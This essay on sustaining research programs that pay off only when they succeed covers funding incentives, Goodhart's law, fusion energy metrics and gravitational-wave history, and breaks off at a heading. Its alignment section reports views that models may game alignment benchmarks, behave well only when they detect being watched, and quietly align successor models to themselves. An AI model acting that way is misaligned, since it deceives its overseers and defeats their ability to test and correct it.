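# Sustaining research programs that pay off only when they succeed

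## What it means for research to pay off only at the end

Some research programs produce nothing usable until someone solves the whole problem. A fusion reactor that uses more energy than it produces has no electricity to sell, even if the shortfall is small. A gravitational-wave detector that is slightly too insensitive to pick up its signal records only noise. In battery research, by contrast, a laboratory that raises storage by 4% has something a manufacturer will buy, and the sale helps fund the next 4%. A program without such sales may run for decades, during which it must find money, recruit people and keep outsiders convinced that the work is making progress. Economists and historians of science study how programs manage this. It has also become a practical question in artificial intelligence, where researchers want to ensure the safety of a kind of system that nobody has built yet.

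A program's *final payoff* is the useful result it exists to produce. A *proxy milestone* is a result that people can check now and take as evidence that the final payoff is nearer. A *by-product* is something useful that the program produces along the way but that isn't its goal. For fusion, the final payoff is a plant that supplies power at a price people will pay. Holding a hotter plasma for longer is a proxy milestone, and a better magnet that people buy for other uses is a by-product. By-products can keep a program funded for years, but strong magnet sales are not evidence that the reactor will work.

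Research programs that have no results yet differ in whether they can measure their progress. A railway tunnel carries no passengers until the crew breaks through, but the engineers know each day how many metres of rock remain, so they can justify asking for two more years. Someone trying to prove an old conjecture may have no such measure. After five years, the approach may be a week from success, or it may contain an error that can't be repaired, so the mathematician can't offer a similar justification for more time. The lack of a measure hurts researchers as much as their funders, because researchers can't tell which of two approaches to drop and so learn very little from failing.

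### Money, people and belief

A program has to keep its funding, talent and credibility for as long as the work takes, and in ordinary science all three depend on results.

Grant committees look at publication lists, citations and near-term plans, which Buchanan, in *In search of the black swans*, complained favours people in established fields. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers likewise blame the pressure to show results quickly and the wide use of bibliometrics (counts of papers and citations). Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, argued that committees discourage risky projects when they judge proposals before the work starts and encourage them when they judge the finished work. Even programs meant for high-risk research lean towards safe projects. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) reports an example from the biologist Carl Bergstrom, Gross's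 co-author, in which the European Research Council boasted in a document that 80% of the projects in a high-risk program had produced major advances, a rate too high for the projects to have been very risky.

Researchers are drawn to fields that produce results because their careers depend on results. Musser describes a study in which Dashun Wang and colleagues tracked the publications of 13,000 American faculty members in science and engineering. Junior staff published heavily in the years before their tenure decision, but "after tenure, people take more risk", Wang said. The job market therefore discourages newcomers from entering a field where they would go ten years without a paper. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) adds a mechanism that doesn't require any individual to be cautious. If risky projects are hard to fund and publish, the laboratories that take them on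 win less credit, and cautious laboratories gradually make up more of the community. In the paper's simulations, risk-taking won out more often as the reward for a risky success grew.

Boldness has rewards at the very top of science. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) compared typical papers in biomedicine and chemistry with the most cited papers and with papers by winners of any of 137 prizes. The highly cited and prize winners' papers used rare, risky strategies more often. But prize winners are by definition people whose gambles succeeded, so a graduate student can't use the comparison to estimate what the average gamble is worth.

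A program has credibility when outsiders believe it is making progress. Few of them can follow the technical argument, so they judge by what the program has delivered. The physicist Didier Sornette, whom Buchanan quotes, thinks this is a poor guide because, if most of the gains come from a handful of rare discoveries, any assessment over a finite period will catch only a few of them and "be highly unreliable", even when the long-run trend is upward. The statistics Buchanan cites come from film revenues, drug sales, patent royalties and technology shares, so applying them to basic science is partly an analogy. The analogy is plausible, and it applies most strongly to a program that expects exactly one discovery.

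### A steady project and a long shot

Suppose a funder must choose between two projects. Project A yields 1 unit of value a year for 20 years. Project B yields nothing for 19 years and then, with a probability of 30%, yields 100 units in year 20. Simple addition makes A worth 20 and B worth 30. Most funders, however, count a benefit now for more than the same benefit later. At a discount rate of 5% a year:

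- A is worth 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05²⁰, or about 12.5.
- B is worth 0.3 × 100/1.05²⁰, or about 11.3.

At a 5% discount rate, A comes out slightly ahead. The two would be equal at a rate just above 4%, or at 5% if B's chance of success were 33% instead of 30%. Nobody knows the odds of a twenty-year research program to within three percentage points, so the calculation gives little reason to choose one over the other.

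It stops looking like one in year 3, when a reviewer assesses both projects. A has delivered 3 units. B has delivered nothing, which would be true by then whether or not it was going to succeed. The reviewer has therefore learned nothing about B's chances and should still put them at 30%. In practice, a committee that compares 3 with 0 will find it hard to keep to that estimate.

A way to measure progress would be valuable here, even though it produces nothing anyone can use. Suppose each project costs half a unit a year. After discounted costs, A is worth about 6.2 and B about 5.1. If a perfect test in year 3 could separate a sound B from a doomed one, and the funder could cancel the doomed ones, B's value would rise to about 8.5, well above A's. Real proxy milestones are less reliable, but they can still provide a lot of information by year 3. If sound projects pass a milestone 90% of the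 time and doomed ones 30% of the time, a pass raises B's chance of success from 30% to about 56%.

If the milestone decides who keeps a grant, teams learn what it takes to pass, including teams whose projects are doomed. Once doomed projects also pass 90% of the time, a pass leaves the odds of success at 30%, where they began. This is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that pushing a metric too far can also do active harm. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), choosing the highest scorers still tends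 to select good projects when extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme gaps between the proxy and the goal. As extreme gaps become more common, they account for more of the top scores, and selecting on those scores becomes useless and eventually harmful.

### Why scientists prefer Project A

The reviewer in year 3 also cannot tell whether a team with nothing to show took on something hard or did very little work. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, built a mathematical model around this ambiguity. It is what economists call a hidden-action model, in which one party pays another for work it cannot watch. In this case, the scientific community rewards individual scientists for their work with jobs and prestige.

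Each scientist chooses an effort *e* and a level of risk *r*, both between 0 and 1. Effort is costly, and each extra bit costs more than the last. Risk has no cost of its own. The project then yields a result of value *v*, which is zero if the result is unpublishable. More effort makes good results likelier. More risk makes an unpublishable result likelier but raises the average value of whatever the scientist does publish. The community sees only *v*, so its reward *w* can depend on nothing else. The scientist's payoff is

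expected value of *u*(*w*(*v*)) − *c*(*e*)

where *c* is the cost of effort and *u* is the satisfaction a reward brings. Each further unit of reward adds less satisfaction than the one before, so scientists dislike gambling with their livelihoods. The public sets the total budget, which grows with the science it gets back.

If the community could observe effort, its best policy would be to pay everyone who works the same amount, whatever they find. Scientists would have nothing to lose from a failed project and would take as much risk as science needs. When effort can't be observed, equal pay rewards idleness, so the community has to pay more for a published result than for none. But scientists then earn less when a project fails, which discourages risky projects because they fail more often. The community could offset this by paying very large rewards for great discoveries. Most scientists'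 income would then depend on luck, which they dislike, and scientists set the rules themselves. They settle for a flatter scale of rewards and more cautious science. The difficulty arises at *v* = 0, because finding nothing is evidence both that a scientist took a risk and that they did little work.

Gross and Bergstrom work through a case in which average productivity equals *e* × *r* × (1 − *r*), where *e* is effort. Productivity peaks at 0.25, with full effort and *r* at one half. Under the rewards that scientists would choose for themselves, it is about 0.203, nearly a fifth less. An imaginary planner who cared mainly about output could get the full 0.25, but the scientists would be worse off. They would do best if everyone could see their effort, so its invisibility harms them as well as science.

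The proof covers only the case where effort changes the chance of publishing but not the quality of what gets published. For the more realistic case, where effort affects both, Gross and Bergstrom give a numerical example and an intuition, but say they have not found a general proof. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single project. Real researchers can run a safe project alongside a risky one, and can often salvage something from the risky one if it fails. Curry, in *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, objects to giving unpublishable results a value of zero, since a recorded failure saves others from repeating it. He also doubts that effort is so hard to observe, and suggests that better line management could track it. Finally, he points out that in the model researchers compete for all research money. A guaranteed basic grant, enough for one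 postdoc or technician for ten years, would in his view reduce the effort they waste on applications that mostly fail.

The doubt about effort does the more damage, because the argument collapses without hidden effort.

 

In Gross and Bergstrom's analysis, the bias towards caution disappears when the community can see effort but not risk. They exclude space missions and high-energy physics for a related reason, because huge teams have to coordinate and everyone can see them working. A half-built fusion machine shows that people have been working in a way that a theorist's notebook does not, so the model best fits small programs whose work is hard to see. The model also leaves out time, so it doesn't cover researchers who wait twenty years for a result or wonder in year 3 whether the entire approach is mistaken. Visible effort would show that Project B's team wasn't lazy, but a reviewer still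 couldn't tell whether the project was sound or doomed.

### Alignment and the test that has not happened

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Some of this work already gives results. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, described a test in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third grades the transcript. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably during 2025. Leike nonetheless called this alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce. His colleague Evan Hubinger explained in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that researchers can find a fault, fix it and try again when a person can check the transcript, but that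 a system smarter than its overseers may have faults too subtle for them to catch. Tests on today's models therefore differ from the final test in more than scale, because they leave out what makes the problem hard, which is that overseers cannot follow the system's work.

Proxy milestones for alignment have an extra weakness because the model being tested can recognise a test. Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies publish. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam predicted that alignment scores will rise "like every other benchmark", but argued that models behave nicely when they detect that they are being watched, which reveals little about what they would do unconstrained.

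Some researchers deny that there is any single decisive test. One is Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He compares the field to bridge-building, where a bridge falls and engineers build the next one better. He argues that each aligned model can help supervise a successor that is only slightly smarter. If he is right, alignment is more like battery research than Project B. Hubinger replied in the discussion under the essay that a misaligned model could do lasting harm without seizing power, because companies will use it to design its successor and it could quietly align that successor to itself. They disagree largely about whether people would notice the failure, since sabotaged research may be easier to miss than a fallen bridge.

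Outsiders can have little evidence for judging even today's models. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), from the evaluation group METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August 2026. They called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, though the review appeared without redactions.

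## Fusion energy: measured progress without a power plant

Outsiders can judge fusion research far more easily than they can judge AI alignment. Nobody has built a fusion power plant after about seventy years of work, but physicists have agreed since the 1950s on the conditions a plant would need and can calculate how far any machine falls short.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. Most programs plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. A deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse to produce a helium nucleus carrying 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron carrying 14.1 million. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at great speed. This requires fuel so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their atoms. The neutrons escape the plasma, and a power plant would turn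 their energy into heat and then electricity. The helium stays behind and helps keep the plasma hot.

There are two main ways to hold such a plasma. Magnetic confinement keeps a thin plasma in place with magnetic fields, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Inertial confinement crushes a tiny capsule of fuel, usually with lasers, so that the fuel burns in the instant before it flies apart.

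### Gain and the triple product

The energy gain, *Q*, is the fusion energy the fuel releases divided by the energy that went into heating it. Physicists call a *Q* of 1 scientific breakeven.

A power plant needs much more than that. Suppose a reactor takes 50 MW of heating and has a *Q* of 5. It releases 250 MW of fusion power, and the heating power also comes back out as heat, so the turbines receive 300 MW. If they turn 40% of it into electricity, the plant generates 120 MW. But heating systems that are also 40% efficient would draw 125 MW, so the plant couldn't power its own heating. With a *Q* of 20, the same plant would generate 420 MW and have 295 MW left to run its pumps and magnets and supply customers. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, estimate that practical power will likely require a *Q* of about 20 or more for magnetic machines and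 100 or more for inertial ones.

In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson worked out what determines the gain. It depends on the plasma's temperature and on the product of two other quantities, its density and the time for which it keeps its heat. Physicists often multiply all three together to get a single figure, the triple product:

triple product = density × temperature × confinement time

Temperature is in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. The confinement time measures how well the plasma is insulated. In a steady plasma, it equals the heat stored in the plasma divided by the power needed to keep it hot.

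ST40, a small tokamak belonging to the British company Tokamak Energy, makes a convenient example. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, took the company's published results and reconstructed its triple product. The plasma held 35 kJ of energy, of which about 70% was ordinary heat, and it absorbed about 2 MW of heating. At its centre it had 5.5 × 10¹⁹ ions per cubic metre at 9.6 keV. So:

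- Confinement time = 0.7 × 35 kJ ÷ 2 MW, or about 0.012 seconds.
- Triple product = (5.5 × 10¹⁹) × 9.6 × 0.012, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ keV s/m³.

A tokamak at 20 keV needs a triple product of roughly 10²¹ m⁻³ keV s to break even, about 160 times what ST40 achieved. ST40 had already reached half the required temperature, so nearly all of the gap lay in density and confinement. The company's engineers can use this calculation to help decide what to work on, and an investor can repeat it by hand.

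### Why a high triple product can mislead

The triple product doesn't correspond to any one value of *Q*. To see why, consider a plasma in a steady state, where the heat going in must balance the heat leaking out. Rearranging that balance gives

*nTτ* = 3*T*² ÷ [(*f* + 1/*Q*) × *R* × *E*/4 − *C*√*T*]

where *n* is the density, *T* the temperature and *τ* the confinement time. *E* is the energy from one fusion reaction, *f* is the fifth of it that the helium carries, *R* is a reaction rate that depends on temperature, and *C*√*T* is the loss to radiation. For any chosen *Q*, everything on the right depends on temperature alone. A machine can therefore make up for half the density with twice the confinement time. It can't make up for a low temperature in the same way, because *R* climbs steeply as a cool plasma warms and then levels off.

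The effect is large. These are the gains that the formula gives for a deuterium-tritium plasma with a triple product of exactly 10²¹, using standard reaction rates:

| Temperature | *Q* |
|---|---|
| 2.6 keV | about 0.2 |
| 5 keV | about 0.85 |
| 15 keV | about 2.7 |
| 40 keV | about 0.85 |

Real plasmas do worse than this because they are cooler towards the edge and contain impurities that radiate heat away. But machines with the same triple product can be well past breakeven or far short of it.

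This has already complicated comparisons between experiments. MagLIF, a device at Sandia National Laboratories that magnetises its fuel and then crushes it, passed a triple product of 10²¹ at only 2.6 keV. On a chart of record triple products it appears level with the line for breakeven, but Wurzel and Hsu point out that they drew that line for a plasma at about 20 keV. Below 4.3 keV, deuterium-tritium fuel loses more energy to radiation than it regains from the helium it produces, so it can't sustain itself however dense or well insulated it is.

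The triple product can also be a poor guide to performance when a plasma is very hot. TFTR, a tokamak at Princeton, set the tokamak record for triple product in 1996 with a plasma at more than 40 keV. The next year JET, a European machine in Oxfordshire, reached the highest *Q* of any tokamak, about two-thirds, without breaking TFTR's record.

In inertial fusion, the triple product no longer tracks progress once the fuel ignites, which happens when the helium it produces heats it faster than it cools. From then on, the gain depends on how much of the surrounding fuel burns. A stronger burn blows the capsule apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time, so the triple product falls as *Q* rises. Wurzel and Hsu stop plotting the leading laser facility on their triple-product charts after its first shot to ignite, in August 2021, and use *Q* instead.

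People with something to sell can also overstate the figure. In their earlier paper, Wurzel and Hsu warned that advocates of a fusion concept sometimes use the pulse length instead of the confinement time. If a plasma lasts a second but loses its heat every hundredth of a second, this makes the figure a hundred times too high. Wurzel and Hsu, one of whom now works for a venture capital firm, restricted their tables mostly to peer-reviewed measurements. This is a sensible defence, but it leaves out companies that don't publish.

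### A false claim, a borrowed laser and an unfunded plan

Fusion researchers learned early how much depends on who does the measuring. In January 1958 the British laboratory at Harwell, where Lawson had done his analysis, announced that a machine called ZETA was producing neutrons. Its director told reporters he was 90% certain they came from fusion in a hot plasma, and newspapers treated the news as the start of a new age of power. By May the laboratory had withdrawn the claim. Instabilities in the plasma had accelerated a small number of nuclei to high speed, and these had produced the neutrons while most of the fuel stayed too cool to produce them, so the neutrons were a poor proxy for the plasma's temperature.

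Ten years later, Soviet physicists faced the same suspicion when they reported at a 1968 conference that their T-3 tokamak had reached about 10 million °C, much hotter than anything comparable in the West. Western physicists doubted the figure because the Soviet team had inferred it indirectly. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet program, invited a British team to Moscow with its own equipment. The visitors fired a laser through the plasma and measured how far the scattered light had spread in wavelength, which gave the speed of the electrons and so their temperature. In 1969 they confirmed the Soviet result. Princeton soon converted its largest machine into a tokamak, and laboratories elsewhere built their own. Kaufman, in *‘It’ll take more’*, counts more than 150 tokamaks that governments have built since the 1960s.

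A single visit, using a method both sides trusted, settled a question that years of Soviet papers might not have settled. The visit also shows the value of a competitor's endorsement, since the British had good reason to hope that T-3 was no better than their own machines.

Once the tokamak was established, the US government, worried by an oil crisis, became willing to spend on fusion. In 1976 its energy research agency published a plan that estimated when different levels of spending would produce a demonstration power plant. The highest level would have produced one by about 1990, and the lowest would never have produced one. In 1980 Congress passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which aimed for a demonstration plant around the turn of the century, but it didn't appropriate the money to match. Oil became cheap again, budgets fell, and by the 1990s spending in real terms was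 below the lowest level in the 1976 plan.

Supporters of fusion still cite the plan when people joke that fusion is always thirty years away. They have a point, since nobody tried the faster schedules to see whether they would have worked. A date with a price is also much more useful for holding a funder to account than a date alone. But the planners were estimating the cost of machines that no one had built, and the later history of large tokamaks suggests that they were too optimistic.

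The slowdown shows in the field's own measure of progress, since no tokamak has beaten the gain (*Q*) that JET reached in 1997. JET released more energy in single experiments before it closed, 59 MJ in 2021 and 69 MJ in 2023, with gains of 0.33 and 0.37, but its operators had designed those campaigns to sustain long pulses and prepare for a larger machine. Physicists learned a good deal about running a reactor during the nearly thirty years that the record has stood. The lack of a new record doesn't mean that the physics failed, because nobody has finished a tokamak powerful enough to set one.

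### Ignition at a weapons laboratory

The first machine to pass breakeven, the National Ignition Facility, had a different sponsor. It is a laser the size of three football fields at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It fires 192 beams into a small metal cylinder, where the light turns into X-rays that crush a BB-sized diamond capsule containing the fuel. Its managers aimed to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012 but missed that deadline.

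Progress over the following years would have been hard to defend to an impatient committee. Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021) described the August 2021 shot, which released more than 1.3 MJ, as 25 times better than the 2018 record. In 2018, nine years after the facility opened, the record was therefore about 0.05 MJ, or roughly 3% of the energy in a full laser pulse. But in December 2022, NIF released 3.15 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a *Q* of 1.5.

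The jump came from the way the fuel heats itself. In Rev's *Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Panel Discussion Transcript* (2022), Livermore's Mark Herrmann described a race between heating and cooling. The plasma constantly loses heat, but if it gets a little hotter, more nuclei fuse and heat it further. Near the threshold, a small improvement can therefore be enough for heating to outpace cooling. Before the December shot, the team had thickened the capsule, made the implosion more symmetrical and raised the laser energy 8% above the previous year's. *Q* measured NIF's current performance, but the staff couldn't use it to predict how long the rest would take or whether they would get there. A gain of 3% in 2018, for example, didn't mean that 97% of the work remained.

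Energy output also varies a lot from shot to shot. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reported that a new capsule design produced 5.0 MJ in February 2025 and 8.6 MJ in April, with about the same laser energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributed the improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser pulse, and gave the April shot a gain of 4.13, still the record in its account of the year. In June another team got 2.4 MJ from a modified target. The record shows what the physics allows, but a power plant of this kind would have to fire several times a second, so its output would depend on the average shot.

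Livermore could keep going after 2012 in part because NIF's main funder, the National Nuclear Security Administration, looks after American nuclear weapons and wasn't waiting for electricity. The United States stopped testing warheads underground in 1992, and igniting fuel in a laboratory lets weapons scientists study some of the same physics. Herrmann told the 2022 panel that they study ignition "to keep our nuclear deterrent safe". In October 2025 they used a 3.6 MJ shot to bombard samples of weapons-grade plutonium with neutrons, to learn how such material would survive a nuclear attack. Some of the plutonium came from an old warhead core and some from a new one made for the W87-1 warhead.

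The same shot counts as a usable result for the weapons program and as a proxy milestone for fusion energy. NIF is therefore only partly an example of research whose benefits come at the end. Its sponsor got useful data from fusion yields far too small to run a power station, and even from experiments that never ignited. Fusion energy researchers got a physics result that their own budgets might not have covered, but they had to accept a machine built for someone else's purpose.

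NIF's future also depends on its weapons mission. In April 2026 NNSA (2026) approved an upgrade to support the stockpile, which will raise the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 2.6 MJ. If it is funded, Brunton expects the upgrade to start operating in 2032, with yields above 30 MJ. Meanwhile, debris has been damaging NIF's final optics, so managers temporarily cut the maximum energy to 1.9 MJ. Brunton said the problem had gone unaddressed because maintenance funding was delayed. Even a program with a powerful sponsor can struggle to pay for upkeep right after its greatest success.

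### Laser energy and electricity

A gain of 4.13 sounds like a power source until one asks what the 1 stands for. NIF's *Q* counts only the light that reaches the target. The laser wastes most of its electricity before that point, and the target wastes most of the light afterwards. Hurricane (2023), a Livermore physicist, listed the energy at each stage and the different definitions of gain that follow. Applied to the December 2022 shot, his typical figures for the fuel and capsule, together with the measured laser energy and Livermore's figure for electricity, give very different answers:

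| What counts as the input | Amount | Gain from 3.15 MJ |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reaching the fuel | 10–20 kJ | about 160–315 |
| X-rays reaching the capsule | 150–250 kJ | about 13–21 |
| Laser light reaching the target | 2.05 MJ | about 1.5 |
| Electricity driving the laser's lamps | nearly 330 MJ | about 0.01 |

Published figures for the electricity differ. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) gives 422 MJ. Herrmann said that the shot drew about 300 MJ from the grid, and slides by Hurricane and by Kritcher (2023), in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, give a range of 300 to 400 MJ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Power Conditioning* gives the laboratory's most specific figure, nearly 330 MJ delivered to the laser's 7,680 flashlamps per shot. Some of the larger figures may reflect how much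 energy the capacitors can hold, which *Overview and status of the power conditioning system* (2001) gave as up to 400 MJ, though the 422 MJ figure exceeds even that. By any of these figures, NIF used far more electricity than it released as fusion energy. At 330 MJ, it returned about 1% of its electricity as fusion energy in 2022 and 2.6% in 2025.

If a plant with NIF's laser turned 40% of its fusion energy into electricity, each shot would have to release about 825 MJ just to recharge the lamps, nearly 100 times the record. The comparison is a little unfair, because Livermore built the laser for power and precision without trying to make it efficient, and a commercial plant would use a more efficient one. But electricity used is still what matters to a buyer of electricity, and it is easy to confuse with the energy in the laser light. Kaufman, who covers energy professionally, wrote that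 the August 2021 shot released about 70% of the power it took to charge and fire the laser. The shot actually released about 70% of the energy in the laser light, which was about 0.4% of the electricity used.

### Private money and paid milestones

Governments paid for nearly all of this, but private investors have since entered the field. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) reported that 56 companies had raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026. That was the largest annual amount in the six years of the industry association's survey, and it brought the total to $14.24 billion.

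Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, has raised about $4 billion of it. It is building a tokamak called SPARC outside Boston. A tokamak's gain rises quickly with the strength of its magnets, so the company bet on a new kind of superconductor that would let a fairly small machine perform like a large one. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writes on the company's own site that outside physicists who reviewed the early design worried mainly about whether anyone could build the magnets. The company therefore built one first. A full-scale test succeeded in 2021, and a $1.8 billion funding round followed.

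The magnet was an unusually good proxy milestone. It addressed the part of the plan that experts doubted most, it could fail publicly, and it cost far less than a reactor. Even if SPARC had failed, the company might still have sold the magnets. The test couldn't show that the plasma would perform as planned, but decades of government tokamak experiments had already given investors some reason to expect that it would.

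The US Department of Energy uses a similar idea to pay companies. Under its Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program, a company agrees on a series of technical goals with the department, pays for the work itself and collects federal money only after the department confirms that it has met a goal. The department chose eight companies in 2023, including Commonwealth, and committed $46 million for the first eighteen months. A company that meets a goal also gains an endorsement from experts who have seen its data. The endorsement is probably worth more than the money, which is about 1% of what the industry raised last year. The arrangement depends on the department being able to refuse easy goals, since companies will propose ones they expect to meet.

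Milestone payments are also a small part of public spending. Kaufman reports that Congress gave the department's fusion science program $790 million in 2024, of which $240 million went to the American share of ITER, the tokamak under construction in France. A Senate report estimated that China had spent between $6.5 billion and $13 billion on commercial fusion since 2021. Commonwealth's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, cites that estimate when he argues for a one-time federal investment of about $10 billion. He also gave an expert briefing for the report, and his company would clearly benefit from the investment.

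The weapons program has also started working with start-ups. In August 2026, NNSA signed an agreement to collaborate with Pacific Fusion as the company broke ground on a research facility in New Mexico (NNSA, 2026). A company that can sell experiments to weapons scientists has a source of income before it can sell power.

### When the power plants are due

SPARC will be the next big test of the private companies' claims. Mumgaard said in July 2026 that it was about 80% complete. He expects it to be assembled and to demonstrate a *Q* above 1 by early to mid-2027. *SPARC (tokamak)*, an encyclopaedia article, gave 2026 for the first plasma, so the date has slipped. The company designed the machine for a gain above 10, which would leave a wide margin even if the plasma performed worse than expected. After SPARC it plans a 400 MW power plant in Virginia called ARC, which should supply the grid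 in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Another company, Helion Energy, has promised electricity to Microsoft by 2028.

ITER is moving much more slowly. Its partners, including China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, designed it to reach a *Q* of 10 and once hoped for first plasma in 2016. In 2024 the organisation announced a schedule under which research will start in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039. If SPARC works roughly on schedule, it will reach ITER's main goal about a decade earlier, at a fraction of the cost. ITER would still be useful because it should hold its plasma for minutes at a time, while SPARC's pulses last about ten seconds.

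Short pulses are one of the main reasons scientists at public laboratories doubt the companies' dates. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within ten years, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds or less. TechSpot reported that he told the Financial Times "you cannot sell anything out of" such a source. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. He allows about ten more years for testing, which puts a commercial reactor around the middle of the century.

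Their doubts concern problems that *Q* does not measure, and neither of them predicts that SPARC will fail. Neutrons damage the reactor's inner wall and make it radioactive, and a failure inside the chamber could shut a plant for months. Tritium is so rare that a plant would have to make its own, which researchers have done only in laboratory conditions. The companies mostly agree about these problems, and in the industry survey they named materials, efficiency and tritium as their main long-term challenges. They disagree with Cowley about how long the solutions will take. His case looks stronger, because materials have to spend years under neutron bombardment before anyone knows how they age, and more money can shorten that only so much.

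Companies also have a reason to give early dates, because investors want a route to revenue. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) compared the latest survey with the first. In 2021 more than two-thirds of 35 companies expected fusion electricity to reach the grid in the 2030s. In 2026, 71% of 56 companies expected it by then. The expected date hasn't moved back, but the companies have five fewer years to meet it. Commonwealth's latest backers may be better able to tolerate a delay. According to Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion*, they are mainly pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and industrial partners, which can wait longer than the venture capitalists of earlier rounds.

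Other companies have further to go and less patient owners. General Fusion, a Canadian firm that joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in 2026, plans to heat plasma by compressing it. In the best shot of an earlier campaign, which used explosives, it raised the density almost 200-fold, but the ions warmed only from 600 to 629 electronvolts because heat leaked out of the plasma faster than the compression could add it. The company has since moved to a new machine. Its shareholders, who can sell on any weekday, will now judge a program whose results arrive years apart. In *The Big Questions Facing Nuclear Fusion Energy*, McCrone (2026) warned that over-promising could make investors and governments lose faith in the whole industry, including companies that kept their own forecasts modest.

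Even a working fusion reactor may not sell its power, since it will have to compete with wind and solar farms that pay nothing for fuel. To account for this, researchers proposed an "economic *Q*" in July 2026 that includes construction costs and the price of energy, according to nuclear-news' *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?* (2026). This measure is closer to the final payoff than any earlier one, but it is much harder to check. Physicists can measure the heat in a plasma, whereas the cost of a commercial fusion plant will remain an estimate until somebody builds one.

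## Gravitational waves: decades of detectors that detected nothing

Fusion researchers could show their funders some fusion, but physicists looking for gravitational waves detected none for more than fifty years. They first detected one in September 2015 with the American Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). Inside Science's *How To Kill A Gravitational Wave* (2016) put LIGO's total cost at about $1.1 billion.

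Einstein predicted in 1916 that accelerating masses send out ripples in space that travel at the speed of light. A passing ripple stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in the perpendicular one. Physicists describe its size as a strain, the change in a length divided by that length. Strains are tiny because distorting space takes enormous energy. In his Nobel lecture, *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, I*, Weiss (2017) calculated that two trains colliding at 100 km/h would produce a strain of 10⁻⁴² at a distance of 300 km. Nobody can make a measurable wave in a laboratory, so physicists had to wait for one from the stars.

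### Weber's claims and the binary pulsar

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland made the first attempt to detect gravitational waves in the 1960s. He suspended large aluminium bars, expecting a passing wave to leave them ringing. Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so he looked for moments when the vibrations of bars in different places jumped at the same time. In 1969 he reported a few such coincidences a day between detectors in Maryland and near Chicago, at a strain of about 10⁻¹⁵. That strain was implausibly large. Weiss noted that if the waves came from the centre of the galaxy, the galaxy would convert all its mass into them within a few million years.

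The report still caused great excitement. Stephen Hawking applied for money to build a detector in the basement of his Cambridge department, according to *Stephen William Hawking* (2020), a biographical memoir. About a dozen groups around the world built bars, many of them more sensitive than Weber's, and by the early 1970s it was becoming clear that none could confirm his result. Weber never withdrew his claim, whereas Harwell had withdrawn its false fusion claim within four months. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) cut off his funding in 1987, and *The Emergence of Gravitational Wave Science* (2016) recounts that he kept working with almost no money until he died in 2000.

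The episode also hurt other researchers. Weiss, who wanted to try a different kind of detector at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent years applying to federal agencies for funding. Their reviewers doubted his method and had become more pessimistic about gravitational-wave research. But Weber's claim brought people into the field. *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010) calls his work decisive for the field's early growth. Groups in Germany and Scotland that started with bar detectors went on to invent much of the optics that LIGO uses.

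The field recovered some credibility through astronomy. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor discovered a pulsar, a neutron star (the collapsed core of a dead star) that sends out regular radio pulses, orbiting a second neutron star about every eight hours. If Einstein was right, the pair should lose energy to gravitational waves and slowly spiral together. Taylor and Joel Weisberg timed the pulses for years and found that the orbit was shrinking at the predicted rate. This was strong indirect evidence that the waves existed. It also gave detector builders a kind of source to look for, since such pairs must eventually collide, but they couldn't tell from it how often a collision happens near enough to detect.

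### How LIGO got its money

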